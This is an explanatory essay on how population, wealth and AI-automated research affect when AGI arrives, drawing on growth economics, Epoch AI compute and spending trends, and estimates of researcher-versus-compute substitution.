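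Fewer births may still leave each worker better off. Moss's *Why the birth rate panic has a blind spot* describes a paper by Acemoglu, David Autor and two colleagues which found that lower birth rates raised output per worker between 1970 and 2020, partly through labour-saving technology. The economists were careful not to extrapolate far into the future, and some of the gain may also have been catch-up growth. Scarce labour probably encourages automation, but this finding does not show that automation would make up for a shrinking supply of researchers.

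### AI that does the research

If AI systems can do research, the number of researchers no longer has to fall with the number of people. Jones names this as one way his result could fail. Cowen (2026), in *The Fertility Crash Will Make the World a Small Town*, expects that there will eventually be billions of AI systems, even as the human population shrinks.

Almeida and colleagues are more doubtful. They simulated three ways AI could help people find ideas and concluded that AI alone may not speed up discovery indefinitely. In their simplest version, AI makes each researcher more productive, and growth still depends on whether the population is rising or falling. But they set AGI aside as science fiction, so their results apply to tools that help researchers, not systems that replace them.

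Even such tools could be enough, because they only have to keep progress going until somebody builds AGI. In the illustration at the start of this section, 800 billion person-years fell short of the 900 billion the technology needed. If AI tools doubled each researcher's output, the same people would do the equivalent of 1,600 billion person-years of work and reach the technology in about 83 years.

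Hanson's pessimism depends on his view that AGI is far off. In 2019 he thought AI was probably at least a century away, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an interview from when GPT-3 was still in the news, he gave a median date of about 2150 and was "pretty sure" that human-level AI wouldn't arrive within thirty years. If building AGI requires innovation to continue at its usual pace until 2150, the world would miss even the latest of his three deadlines, around 2115. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* he counts human-level AI before the pause among the "off chances".

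AI progress since then has made those dates much harder to defend. Even if the AI Futures forecast of 2027 for an AI that can take over AI research is 25 years too early, that AI would still arrive before the population peak Hanson assumed.

Hanson replies that impressive demonstrations have misled people in every decade since 1950. He prefers to track how much the world pays for AI relative to human workers, and he expected that share to stay low for a long time. But payments could lag well behind what AI can do, especially if companies use their best systems for their own research first. A shrinking population could stop AGI only if AI progress stalled soon and stayed slow for several decades, and AI tools added too little to make up for the missing researchers. That could happen, but it looks much less likely than it did in 2023.

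## The view that population and wealth hardly move the date

A shrinking population could stop AGI only if AGI is still a long way off. If AGI is close, perhaps no realistic change in population or wealth would move its arrival by much. The argument is that a few companies do the leading work and multiply their resources every year, while populations and economies change by a few per cent at most.

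### A few companies that outgrow every country

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) together had as much computing power at the end of 2025 as about 6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of roughly 100,000 chips to 1.7 million. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year would take about 96 years to grow 17-fold (this reference's own calculation).

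Spending has risen just as steeply. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Staff numbers have grown more slowly, but on one set of estimates they are still rising about 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold at Anthropic.

This happened because investors moved money into AI from other uses and the companies hired people who already had jobs, not because the world became richer or more populous. The companies can also take over chips that other firms use now. The five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

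A country's population is also a poor guide to the size of its AI industry. China has about four times as many people as the United States, but its six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. American limits on chip exports and China's lower income per person explain some of this gap.

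### How far extra wealth moves the date

A short formula shows why fast growth matters so much. Suppose AGI arrives when some input, such as the computing power that goes into the largest training run, reaches a fixed level X*. The input stands at X₀ today and grows at a continuous rate g, so after t years it is X₀e^(gt). It reaches X* after T years, where:

T = ln(X*/X₀)/g

Now raise the input by a fraction ε (epsilon), both today and at every later date. It starts from (1 + ε)X₀ instead and reaches X* after T′ years:

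T′ = [ln(X*/X₀) − ln(1 + ε)]/g

Subtract one from the other, and AGI arrives sooner by:

T − T′ = ln(1 + ε)/g

X* has dropped out, so you need only the size of the boost and the growth rate, not the amount of computing power AGI takes. An input that multiplies by m each year has a continuous growth rate of ln m.

The latest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), is that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That makes g about 1.61. A world that is 10 per cent richer and spends the same share of its output on AI has 10 per cent more to spend on chips, so ε is 0.1 and ln(1 + ε) is about 0.095. Dividing that by 1.61 gives 0.059 years, so AGI would arrive about 22 days sooner. In a world twice as rich, it would arrive only about five months sooner.

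If the input grew only as fast as the world economy, the same 10 per cent would equal about 3.2 years of growth. World output grows by roughly 3 per cent a year. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) projects 3.1 per cent for 2026 and 3.2 per cent for 2027. The table gives cases in between. The growth rates in the first four rows come from Epoch AI, and the other two columns are this reference's own calculations.

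| Input that has to reach a fixed level | Growth per year | A 10% boost brings AGI forward by | Cut needed for a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the largest training runs | 5 times | 22 days | 80% |
| Cost of those training runs | 3.5 times | 28 days | 71% |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | 2.5 times | 38 days | 60% |
| Computing power a fixed yearly budget buys | 1.49 times | 87 days | 33% |
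| An input that grows with the world economy | 1.03 times | 3.2 years | 3% |

The last column shows how large a cut in computing power would cause a given delay. If computing power grows fivefold a year, a one-year delay means having only a fifth as much at every date, a cut of 80 per cent. Governments that deliberately slowed AI development might cause a cut that large, but a recession or a fall in the birth rate would cause a far smaller one.

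Faster economic growth brings AGI forward little more than a higher level of wealth does. Suppose AGI is ten years away and the economy grows by 4 per cent a year instead of 3. By the end, the world is about 10 per cent richer than it would have been, and AGI arrives about 22 days earlier. If AI's inputs grew only in step with the economy, the extra percentage point of growth would bring AGI forward by about two and a half years.

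### What the formula assumes

The fivefold figure is uncertain, but that hardly affects the answer. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent range of four to six times a year, which changes the 22 days to between 19 and 25. A bigger worry is that the figure is an average since 2020. Epoch AI had little data on the leading companies' own models after early 2025, so the figure describes the past few years better than it describes 2026.

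The formula also assumes that 10 per cent more money buys 10 per cent more computing power. In the short run it probably buys less, because chip factories take time to build. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in 2026 as companies competed for a limited supply. If some of the extra money only raises prices, AGI arrives less than 22 days sooner.

A lack of money may not be what holds AI companies back. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's building programme as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. If investors already provide as much money as the companies can use, a richer world would do little to bring AGI sooner.

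If better methods reduce the computing power AGI needs by some percentage every year, the gap closes faster than g implies, so a given boost brings AGI forward by fewer days. The exception is a boost that also speeds up the search for better methods, because it both adds computing power and reduces the amount AGI needs.

The most questionable assumption is that the boost doesn't change when the boom starts. The formula starts from today, when inputs are already multiplying every year. But that growth needed cheap chips, the internet and decades of computer science. If the world had been 10 per cent richer since 1950, the boom might have started years earlier. So the 22-day figure applies only to changes in wealth from now on, and doesn't measure how much past population and wealth contributed to AGI's arrival.

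### Why population does even less

Population changes slowly. Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, reports that the growth rate peaked in 1963 at just over 2 per cent a year and had fallen below 1 per cent by 2020. If the rate jumped from 1 per cent back to 2 per cent tomorrow, the world would have about 5 per cent more people after five years than it otherwise would. Nearly all of these extra people would be under five and decades away from doing any research, but even if each of them added as much to AI as everybody else does, AGI would arrive about 11 days sooner (this reference's own illustration).

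The forecasting dispute from the first section makes little difference on this scale. If a world at the UN's projected peak of 10.3 billion people had proportionately more computing power than one at the 9 billion its critics project, it would reach AGI about a month sooner. Over the past decade, the UN has cut its own projection for 2100 by 700 million people, or 6 per cent, which by the same reasoning would change the date by about two weeks.

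Economic history offers some support for looking elsewhere. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, breaks down the 2 per cent a year by which American income per person has grown, of which population supplied only 0.3 percentage points:

| Source of growth since 1950 | Percentage points a year | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | Nearly one extra year per decade, each worth 5 to 7% in productivity |
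| More of the population in work | 0.2 | A rise from about 55% to 62%, as women took jobs |
| Better use of people and resources | 0.3 | Mainly less discrimination against women and Black Americans |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | What remains after the other items |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Labour force growth of 1% a year, times a γ of 1/3 |
| Total | 2.0 | |

Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its weakest part is the split between the two research items. New ideas account for 1 percentage point of growth, but he can't observe how much of that came from a bigger labour force and how much from a larger share of it doing research. He therefore assumes a value for γ, which measures how strongly extra researchers raise income. If γ is 1/2 instead of 1/3, the research share's contribution falls to 0.5 points and population's rises to 0.5, which is still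 only a quarter of total growth (this reference's own calculation).

The breakdown also measures how much a labour force growing by 1 per cent a year contributed to income, which is a slightly different question from the one about AGI. A much larger labour force would have contributed more. In Jones's model, population growth is the only source of growth that can last forever, though the temporary sources matter more for a question about the next few decades.

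For example, Jones describes a study which found that the research effort behind smaller transistors on computer chips grew 18-fold from the early 1970s, while the number of transistors on a chip rose by about 35 per cent a year. World population roughly doubled over that time. Nearly all of the extra effort came from companies putting more people and money into chips, rather than from population growth.

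### The effective altruists' assessment

In 2022 a group of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, assessed whether raising population growth should be one of their priorities. They assumed that the distant future matters a great deal and that creating happy people is good in itself. Both assumptions favour a larger population, but the group still concluded that raising population growth fell well short of being a priority.

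Part of their reasoning was economic. They used Jones's breakdown to argue that the other sources of growth can continue for decades. By their count, about 1 per cent of Americans work in research. If that share kept growing by 2 per cent a year, it would take 90 years to reach 6 per cent. They admitted that the average researcher would become less able as the share rose. Even so, persuading more people to become researchers looks like an easier way to increase research over the next century than persuading more people to have children.

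They also thought it more likely than not that within a thousand years people will be able to create "artificial people", such as copies of human minds that run on computers. The number of minds would then depend on how many computers there are, and the number of babies born in the 2020s would make little difference.

They discussed AI only briefly. They argued that a change in birth rates would do little about dangers concentrated in the next few decades, because most of its effect comes once the extra children have grown up. They concluded that changing population growth won't affect the risk from AI if AGI arrives soon. This reasoning seems sound for births. But they considered only higher fertility and lower child mortality as ways to increase the population, so it doesn't cover migration, which can move a trained adult into AI research within months.

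They also conceded that a larger population might bring the first artificial minds forward, because more people means more research in every period. This counts against the view. They didn't estimate the size of the effect, but it could be the most important one a larger population has if the first such minds are dangerous or if their arrival shapes everything afterwards. Their argument that biology stops mattering applies only after artificial minds exist, so it doesn't show that population has no effect on when those minds first appear.

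### Whether AGI arrives before the growth slows

The g in the formula is the growth rate just before AGI arrives, which could be much lower than today's. As this reference's own illustration, suppose computing power grows fivefold a year until the start of 2030 and by 3 per cent a year after that. If AGI needs 90 per cent of the 2030 level, it arrives just before the slowdown, and a 10 per cent boost to computing power brings it forward by 22 days. If AGI needs 120 per cent of the 2030 level, a third more than in the first case, the same boost brings it forward from 6.2 years after the slowdown to 2.9 years after, a gain over fifty times as large.

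Epoch AI reports that growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the evidence for that isn't statistically significant. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computing power since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that extending runs beyond about nine months isn't worthwhile, a limit that the leading companies will reach around 2027. Spending also can't grow faster than the economy forever.

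A slowdown in computing power could delay AI progress by years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of task that AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. This length and the computing power used in training both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, spending on computing power also leads to better methods, so task length grows in proportion to computing power. Under OpenAI's own projection of its future computing power, AI that completes month-long tasks 80 per cent of the time arrives seven years later than a simple extension of the trend implies. The model assumes that AI cannot rapidly improve its own software without more chips. If it can, a shortage of chips would matter less.

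But slower growth in spending alone wouldn't produce the three-year effect in the bottom row of the table. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, a 10 per cent boost would move the date by about three months even if AI budgets stopped growing. For the effect to last years, chips would also have to almost stop improving. That could happen eventually, since steady progress in chips has needed an ever-growing research effort, but it would probably take decades.

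The view therefore depends on AGI arriving while its inputs still grow quickly. If AGI arrives within a few years, as some forecasters expect, a realistic change in population or wealth from now on moves the date by days or weeks. If AGI has still not arrived by 2060, after spending has levelled off and chips have nearly stopped improving, the same change could move the date by years.

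## Whether AI progress depends on researchers or on computing power

Extra people and extra money make AGI arrive sooner only if AI research is short of them. Suppose ten researchers share a cluster of chips and each waits a week to run an experiment. An eleventh researcher would mostly make the queue longer, so the laboratory would do better to buy chips. In that case money limits its progress, and population size hardly matters. But if the chips stand idle because nobody has an idea worth testing, the laboratory needs more talented people.

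If AI systems think of the ideas and run the experiments, the number of people stops mattering, whether progress depends on researchers or on computing power. Money still matters because those systems also run on chips.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence on research productivity comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treat a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, or the growth each researcher produces. Across a range of industries, products and firms, they found that research effort had risen substantially while productivity had fallen sharply. The 18-fold rise in chip research mentioned in the last section comes from this study, and it means that each researcher contributed less than 6 per cent as much to the growth rate as in the early 1970s.

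The chip figures also give a rough value for β. The formula for long-run growth, g = λn/β, can be rearranged as λ/β = g/n. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year (g), and research effort rose 18-fold over some 43 years, or nearly 7 per cent a year (n). That makes λ/β about 5, so β is about 0.2 if λ is 1 (this reference's own calculation). With a β of 0.2, each doubling of density raises the effort needed for the next one by only about 15 per cent. Effort still rose 18-fold because density doubled about 22 times. Jones's β for the whole economy is around 3, which means that each doubling of technology takes eight times the effort of the one before.

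Economists can infer only the ratio of λ to β from steady growth, so they have to estimate λ separately. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects earlier estimates, which range from 0.10 to 0.85 and are mostly below 0.5. At a λ of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 23 per cent. Some of the collected studies also estimate the effect of existing knowledge, and these imply a β between about −0.4 and 1, far below Jones's figure. A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find. Several of the studies count patents, though, and a patent today may add less to technology than one did in 1970. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) survey the available methods and warn that estimates can be highly uncertain or unreliable.

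These estimates also don't separate people from money very well. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. A company that buys a $10 million machine therefore counts as having hired more researchers.

### Estimates for AI

For AI, A can stand for the efficiency of its methods. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computing power, A doubles. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use an estimate that efficiency triples every year and assume that research effort, which combines researchers and computing power, also triples each year. That makes λ/β about 1, so doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency.

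Other estimates of efficiency growth imply very different ratios. One that Cunningham and colleagues cite is tenfold a year, which would make λ/β about 2.1. Another, for small systems, is only 1.5-fold a year, which would make it about 0.4 (both ratios are this reference's own calculations). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Most of these values lie between Jones's ratio for the whole economy, about 0.3, and the ratio of 5 for chips.

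None of this shows whether researchers or chips caused the progress. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Because both grew at similar rates, we can't tell much from past progress about what would happen if only one of them grew.

### Doubling the researchers but not the chips

Researchers and computing power are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. For example, a laboratory with more researchers could plan its experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, perhaps because testing each promising idea takes a lot of computing power.

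Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, E. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. If researchers (L) and computing power (K) are equally important at the start, the standard formula is:

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (E − 1)/E

The table shows how research effort changes as the number of researchers grows and computing power stays fixed (this reference's own illustration). Both inputs start at 1, and so does research effort.

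| Elasticity of substitution | 10% more researchers | Twice as many | 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.05 | 1.47 | 35 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 1.05 | 1.50 | 50 |

The elasticity hardly matters for a realistic change in population unless it is close to zero, but it matters a great deal if AI systems supply the equivalent of a hundred times as many researchers.

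The effect of a 10 per cent change in the number of researchers depends more on how important researchers are to begin with. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory spends its money efficiently, raising an input by 1 per cent raises research effort by a percentage equal to that input's share of the budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. On that estimate, 10 per cent more researchers would raise research effort by about 3 per cent. Since research effort triples every year, this would put it about 11 days ahead of schedule (again this reference's own illustration).

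### What four laboratories bought

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how AI laboratories responded to prices. If laboratories buy much more computing power per researcher when it gets cheaper relative to wages, researchers and computing power are probably substitutes. The paper uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Nobody has published an experiment that gives a laboratory more researchers but no more chips.

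The first version of the estimate counts computing power directly and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so researchers and computing power look like strong substitutes. The second version counts how many experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of its largest models, and gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean the two are perfect complements.

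The two versions disagree because the first uses the price of computing power and the second uses the price of a full-scale experiment. These prices can move in opposite directions. For example, if the price of a calculation halves while the largest training runs become eight times bigger, a full-scale experiment costs four times as much (this reference's own illustration). Over the decade, wages made up a falling share of the laboratories' research spending. In the first version, this is interpreted as a switch to computing power as it became cheaper. In the second, laboratories devoted more of their budgets to experiments even as these became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

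Each version has a serious weakness. If the first were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change its estimate, but it moves the estimate from 2.58 to about zero. The 2.58 estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 using only the years from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 if the price of computing power is calculated differently, which would imply that researchers and computing power are complements rather than substitutes.

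The second version gives similar answers in all these checks, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every laboratory always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This implies that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs they wanted to study. The ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent.

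Which version is closer to the truth may depend on how far laboratories can rely on small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale predicts the full-scale result, a laboratory can try a thousand ideas with the computing power needed for one full-scale test. Whitfill and Wu point out that computing power remains a bottleneck if that ratio stays at a thousand while models keep growing. To remove the bottleneck, researchers or AI systems would have to keep getting better at predicting full-scale results from small tests.

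Recent work on where better methods come from suggests that this is difficult. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest systems but only 1.5-fold for small ones, so some of the best new methods are much less useful without a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better methods improve AI only until they need more computing power than is available, and progress then stops until somebody buys more chips.

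Computing power is therefore needed both to find better methods and to benefit from them. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that money, rather than the number of researchers, is the main limit on AI progress.

### AI systems as researchers

AI labour could make the supply of people even less important. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, that comes to $150,000 a year (this reference's own calculation). OpenAI is buying research help with money and chips, without having to wait for more people to grow up and become researchers.

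Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index Anthropic uses to try to measure how much of its research AI does. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. At AL3, AI collaborates under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or higher, with none at AL5.

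The index is a prototype that Anthropic built from its internal records, such as Slack messages. It also measures AI's share of the work, which may differ a lot from its share of the progress. AI could lead a quarter of all tasks and still contribute little to the handful of ideas that matter most.

The work that AI can't do may also limit how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the remainder at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent, it would go ten times as fast (both figures are this reference's own illustration). The Decoder reports that people's review of AI-written code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. While such tasks remain, the people who can do them may become more valuable, even if demand for other researchers falls.

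*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of complementary tasks. In the model, better AI gets more research out of a given amount of computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The remaining human tasks limit the gains from efficiency alone, so a lasting speed-up depends heavily on how fast their share falls. The model leaves out the possibility that experiments or training runs become the bottleneck.

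### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

Better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating progress even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. Their condition is:

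return to research × extra research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research, λ/β, is assumed to be 1. The 6.5 means that a 1 per cent gain in the efficiency of AI methods adds 0.065 points to the index. If each point raises research effort by 15 per cent, 0.065 points raise effort by about 1 per cent, which eventually produces another 1 per cent gain in efficiency. At 15 per cent per point, the loop therefore just sustains itself, and above that it accelerates.

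They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey Anthropic staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, an initial 1 per cent gain leads to a second of about 0.6 per cent and a third of less than 0.4 per cent, so the loop dies out.

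The 9 per cent is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because their labour is only part of what research needs. But it is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful, so the latest systems may add more per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The returns of 1.2 to 1.9 mentioned above would lower it to between 8 and 13 per cent (this reference's own calculation), and at the low end the loop would already sustain itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that AI hasn't reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably getting close.

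Newer evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the first section's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power hadn't caused the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). By this reference's own calculation, AI's added contribution would then be about 40 per cent of the current pace.

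The doubling depends on how METR analyses the tests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analyses, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The tests mostly have clear right answers, so they may exaggerate progress on messier work. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident about this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which makes the conclusions hard for outsiders to check.

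Anthropic kept adding staff and chips, so a doubled pace doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. A small number of human researchers therefore still matters a great deal, but the total supply matters less than it did two years ago and will probably matter even less in another two.

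### Experiments that could settle it

The most direct test would be to give randomly chosen teams more researchers, more computing power or both, and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive. Laboratories could do it more cheaply by using AI systems as the extra researchers. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

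Asking managers about a doubling of researchers might not be enough, however, because few could tell the possible results apart. In the table above, twice as many researchers raise research effort by 33 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 47 per cent at 2.58. Ten times as many would raise it 1.8-fold in the first case and 4.6-fold in the second (this reference's own calculation), a difference that managers might notice. If ten times as many researchers barely helped, computing power would be the bottleneck, and wealth would matter much more than population.

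To test whether AI can replace human researchers, a laboratory could hold one team's staff and computing power constant for a year while giving the team each new AI system as it appeared. If the team's progress kept accelerating and people did less and less of the work, the number of human researchers would soon have little effect on when AGI arrives.

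## Whether AI spending follows national wealth and population

AI spending can grow because the world economy grows, because the AI spending share (the fraction of world output spent on building and running AI) rises, or both. If the share stayed constant, spending would grow only as fast as the economy. Most published figures count only capital spending, which includes data centres, chips and other equipment but not salaries or electricity.

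### How much of the growth came from the economy

Four American companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, pay for much of the world's AI hardware. Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* puts their combined capital spending in 2025 at $410 billion. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend up to $725 billion that year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. That would be 77 per cent more than in 2025. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the plans totalled $720 billion to $740 billion by the end of October.

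Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* puts world output in 2026 at $123.6 trillion, using IMF data from October 2025. A year later the IMF expected growth of 3.1 per cent in 2026 and inflation of 4.7 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Together, growth and inflation at these rates raise output by about 8 per cent before adjusting for inflation.

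If the four companies had spent the same share of world output as in 2025, their spending would also have risen by 8 per cent, from $410 billion to about $443 billion. They are spending about $730 billion. Economic growth and inflation therefore account for roughly $33 billion of the $320 billion increase, and the rest comes from the companies spending a larger share of world output. Without inflation, economic growth accounts for about $13 billion. World population grows by less than 1 per cent a year, which on its own would have added at most $4 billion (all calculations are this reference's own).

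The decade before looks similar. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites a Bloomberg count in which the same four companies spent $31 billion a decade ago and $359 billion in 2025, nearly 12 times as much. If world output grew by 5 per cent a year in dollars over that time, it rose about 1.6-fold, and the companies' spending rose about sevenfold relative to it (this reference's own illustration). Bloomberg's total for 2025 is $51 billion below Mint's, perhaps because companies define capital spending differently and only some include leased equipment. Both counts imply growth of around 80 per cent in 2026.

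Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon spent $79 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $51 billion went to its cloud computing division and the rest to other parts of the company, including its shops and deliveries. Removing the non-AI spending makes the economy look even less important. If the four companies spent $150 billion on other things in both years, their AI spending more than doubled, from $260 billion to $580 billion (this is again the reference's own illustration).

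Nobody knows exactly what share of output goes to AI. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) treats whatever the big American companies spend above their 2022 level as AI spending, then adds private companies and companies in other countries. This gives about $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, or 0.9 per cent of world output. The bank's figure for the United States alone is 1.8 per cent of American output. Juniewicz's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (2026) puts the American share much lower, at about 0.8 per cent for the first quarter, counting data centre construction, networking equipment and purchases of computers above their earlier trend. Part of the gap arises because spending rose quickly during the year, but the true share could still be well below the bank's estimate.

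### How long the share can keep rising

The four companies' spending has gone from about 0.36 to 0.59 per cent of world output in a year, so their share has grown by 65 per cent. If a share starts at s₀ and multiplies by m each year, it reaches a higher level s* after:

ln(s*/s₀)/ln m years

The next table applies this to the four companies and to Goldman Sachs's wider estimate. The last row uses a slower pace because the bank expects the worldwide share to rise by about 44 per cent in 2027, from 0.9 to 1.3 per cent. The years are this reference's own calculation.

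| Spending counted | Share in 2026 | Growth of the share per year | Reaches 2% after | Reaches 5% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies | 0.59% | 65% | 2.4 years | 4.3 years |
| All AI investment | 0.9% | 65% | 1.6 years | 3.4 years |
| All AI investment | 0.9% | 44% | 2.2 years | 4.7 years |

At these rates the share passes 2 per cent in 2028 and 5 per cent around 2030. Five per cent of this year's world output is over $6 trillion. Another six years at 65 per cent growth would take the four companies' spending from 5 per cent to all of world output, so growth has to slow long before then. Once the share stops rising, AI spending can grow only as fast as the economy, about 3 per cent a year after inflation.

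AI investment could peak well short of 5 per cent of GDP. Goldman Sachs says investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2 to 5 per cent. It expects worldwide AI investment to reach only 1.4 per cent of GDP in 2028, barely above the 2027 level. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, reports a consensus that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will stay at about 3 per cent of GDP from 2027 to 2029, up from 1.4 per cent in 2025.

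These forecasts deserve some suspicion, because forecasters have expected slower growth before. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* found that spending by the four companies and Oracle had grown 70 per cent a year since the release of GPT-4, and that the same trend would bring it to $770 billion in 2026. Analysts and the companies predicted less, but the companies then raised their plans, and the four now expect to spend up to $740 billion, not counting Oracle. Several have said they will spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.

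The way they pay for it has changed. Free cash flow is the money a company has left from its operations after capital spending. The four companies' combined free cash flow over the past twelve months was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the third quarter only Microsoft's was positive. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds SpaceX's plans, which bring total planned spending to as much as $828 billion, and notes that some companies want to borrow or raise more money to pay for it.

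This makes national wealth more relevant than it was. A company needs a rich country's savings if it borrows hundreds of billions of dollars for chips instead of paying for them out of its own profits. Lenders will also want evidence that AI earns enough to repay them, and a richer world doesn't guarantee that.

AI could raise the limit on AI spending by making the economy grow faster. *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 中国证券报, describes an IMF scenario in which AI investment pays off unusually well. In that scenario, world output in 2029 is only 0.6 per cent higher than in the IMF's main forecast. If AI spending stayed a fixed share of output, it would rise by the same 0.6 per cent relative to that forecast.

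### When computing power might slow down

Computing power can keep growing quickly for a while after spending levels off, because chips improve. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with a data centre for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, planned to hold 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips in 2026. It estimates that the total computing power of such systems grows about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. By this reference's own calculation, that growth comes from having about 19 times as many chips, each about eight times as fast. With the same number of chips, computing power would have grown only about 1.7-fold a year, and with a fixed budget it would have grown less, because newer chips cost more.

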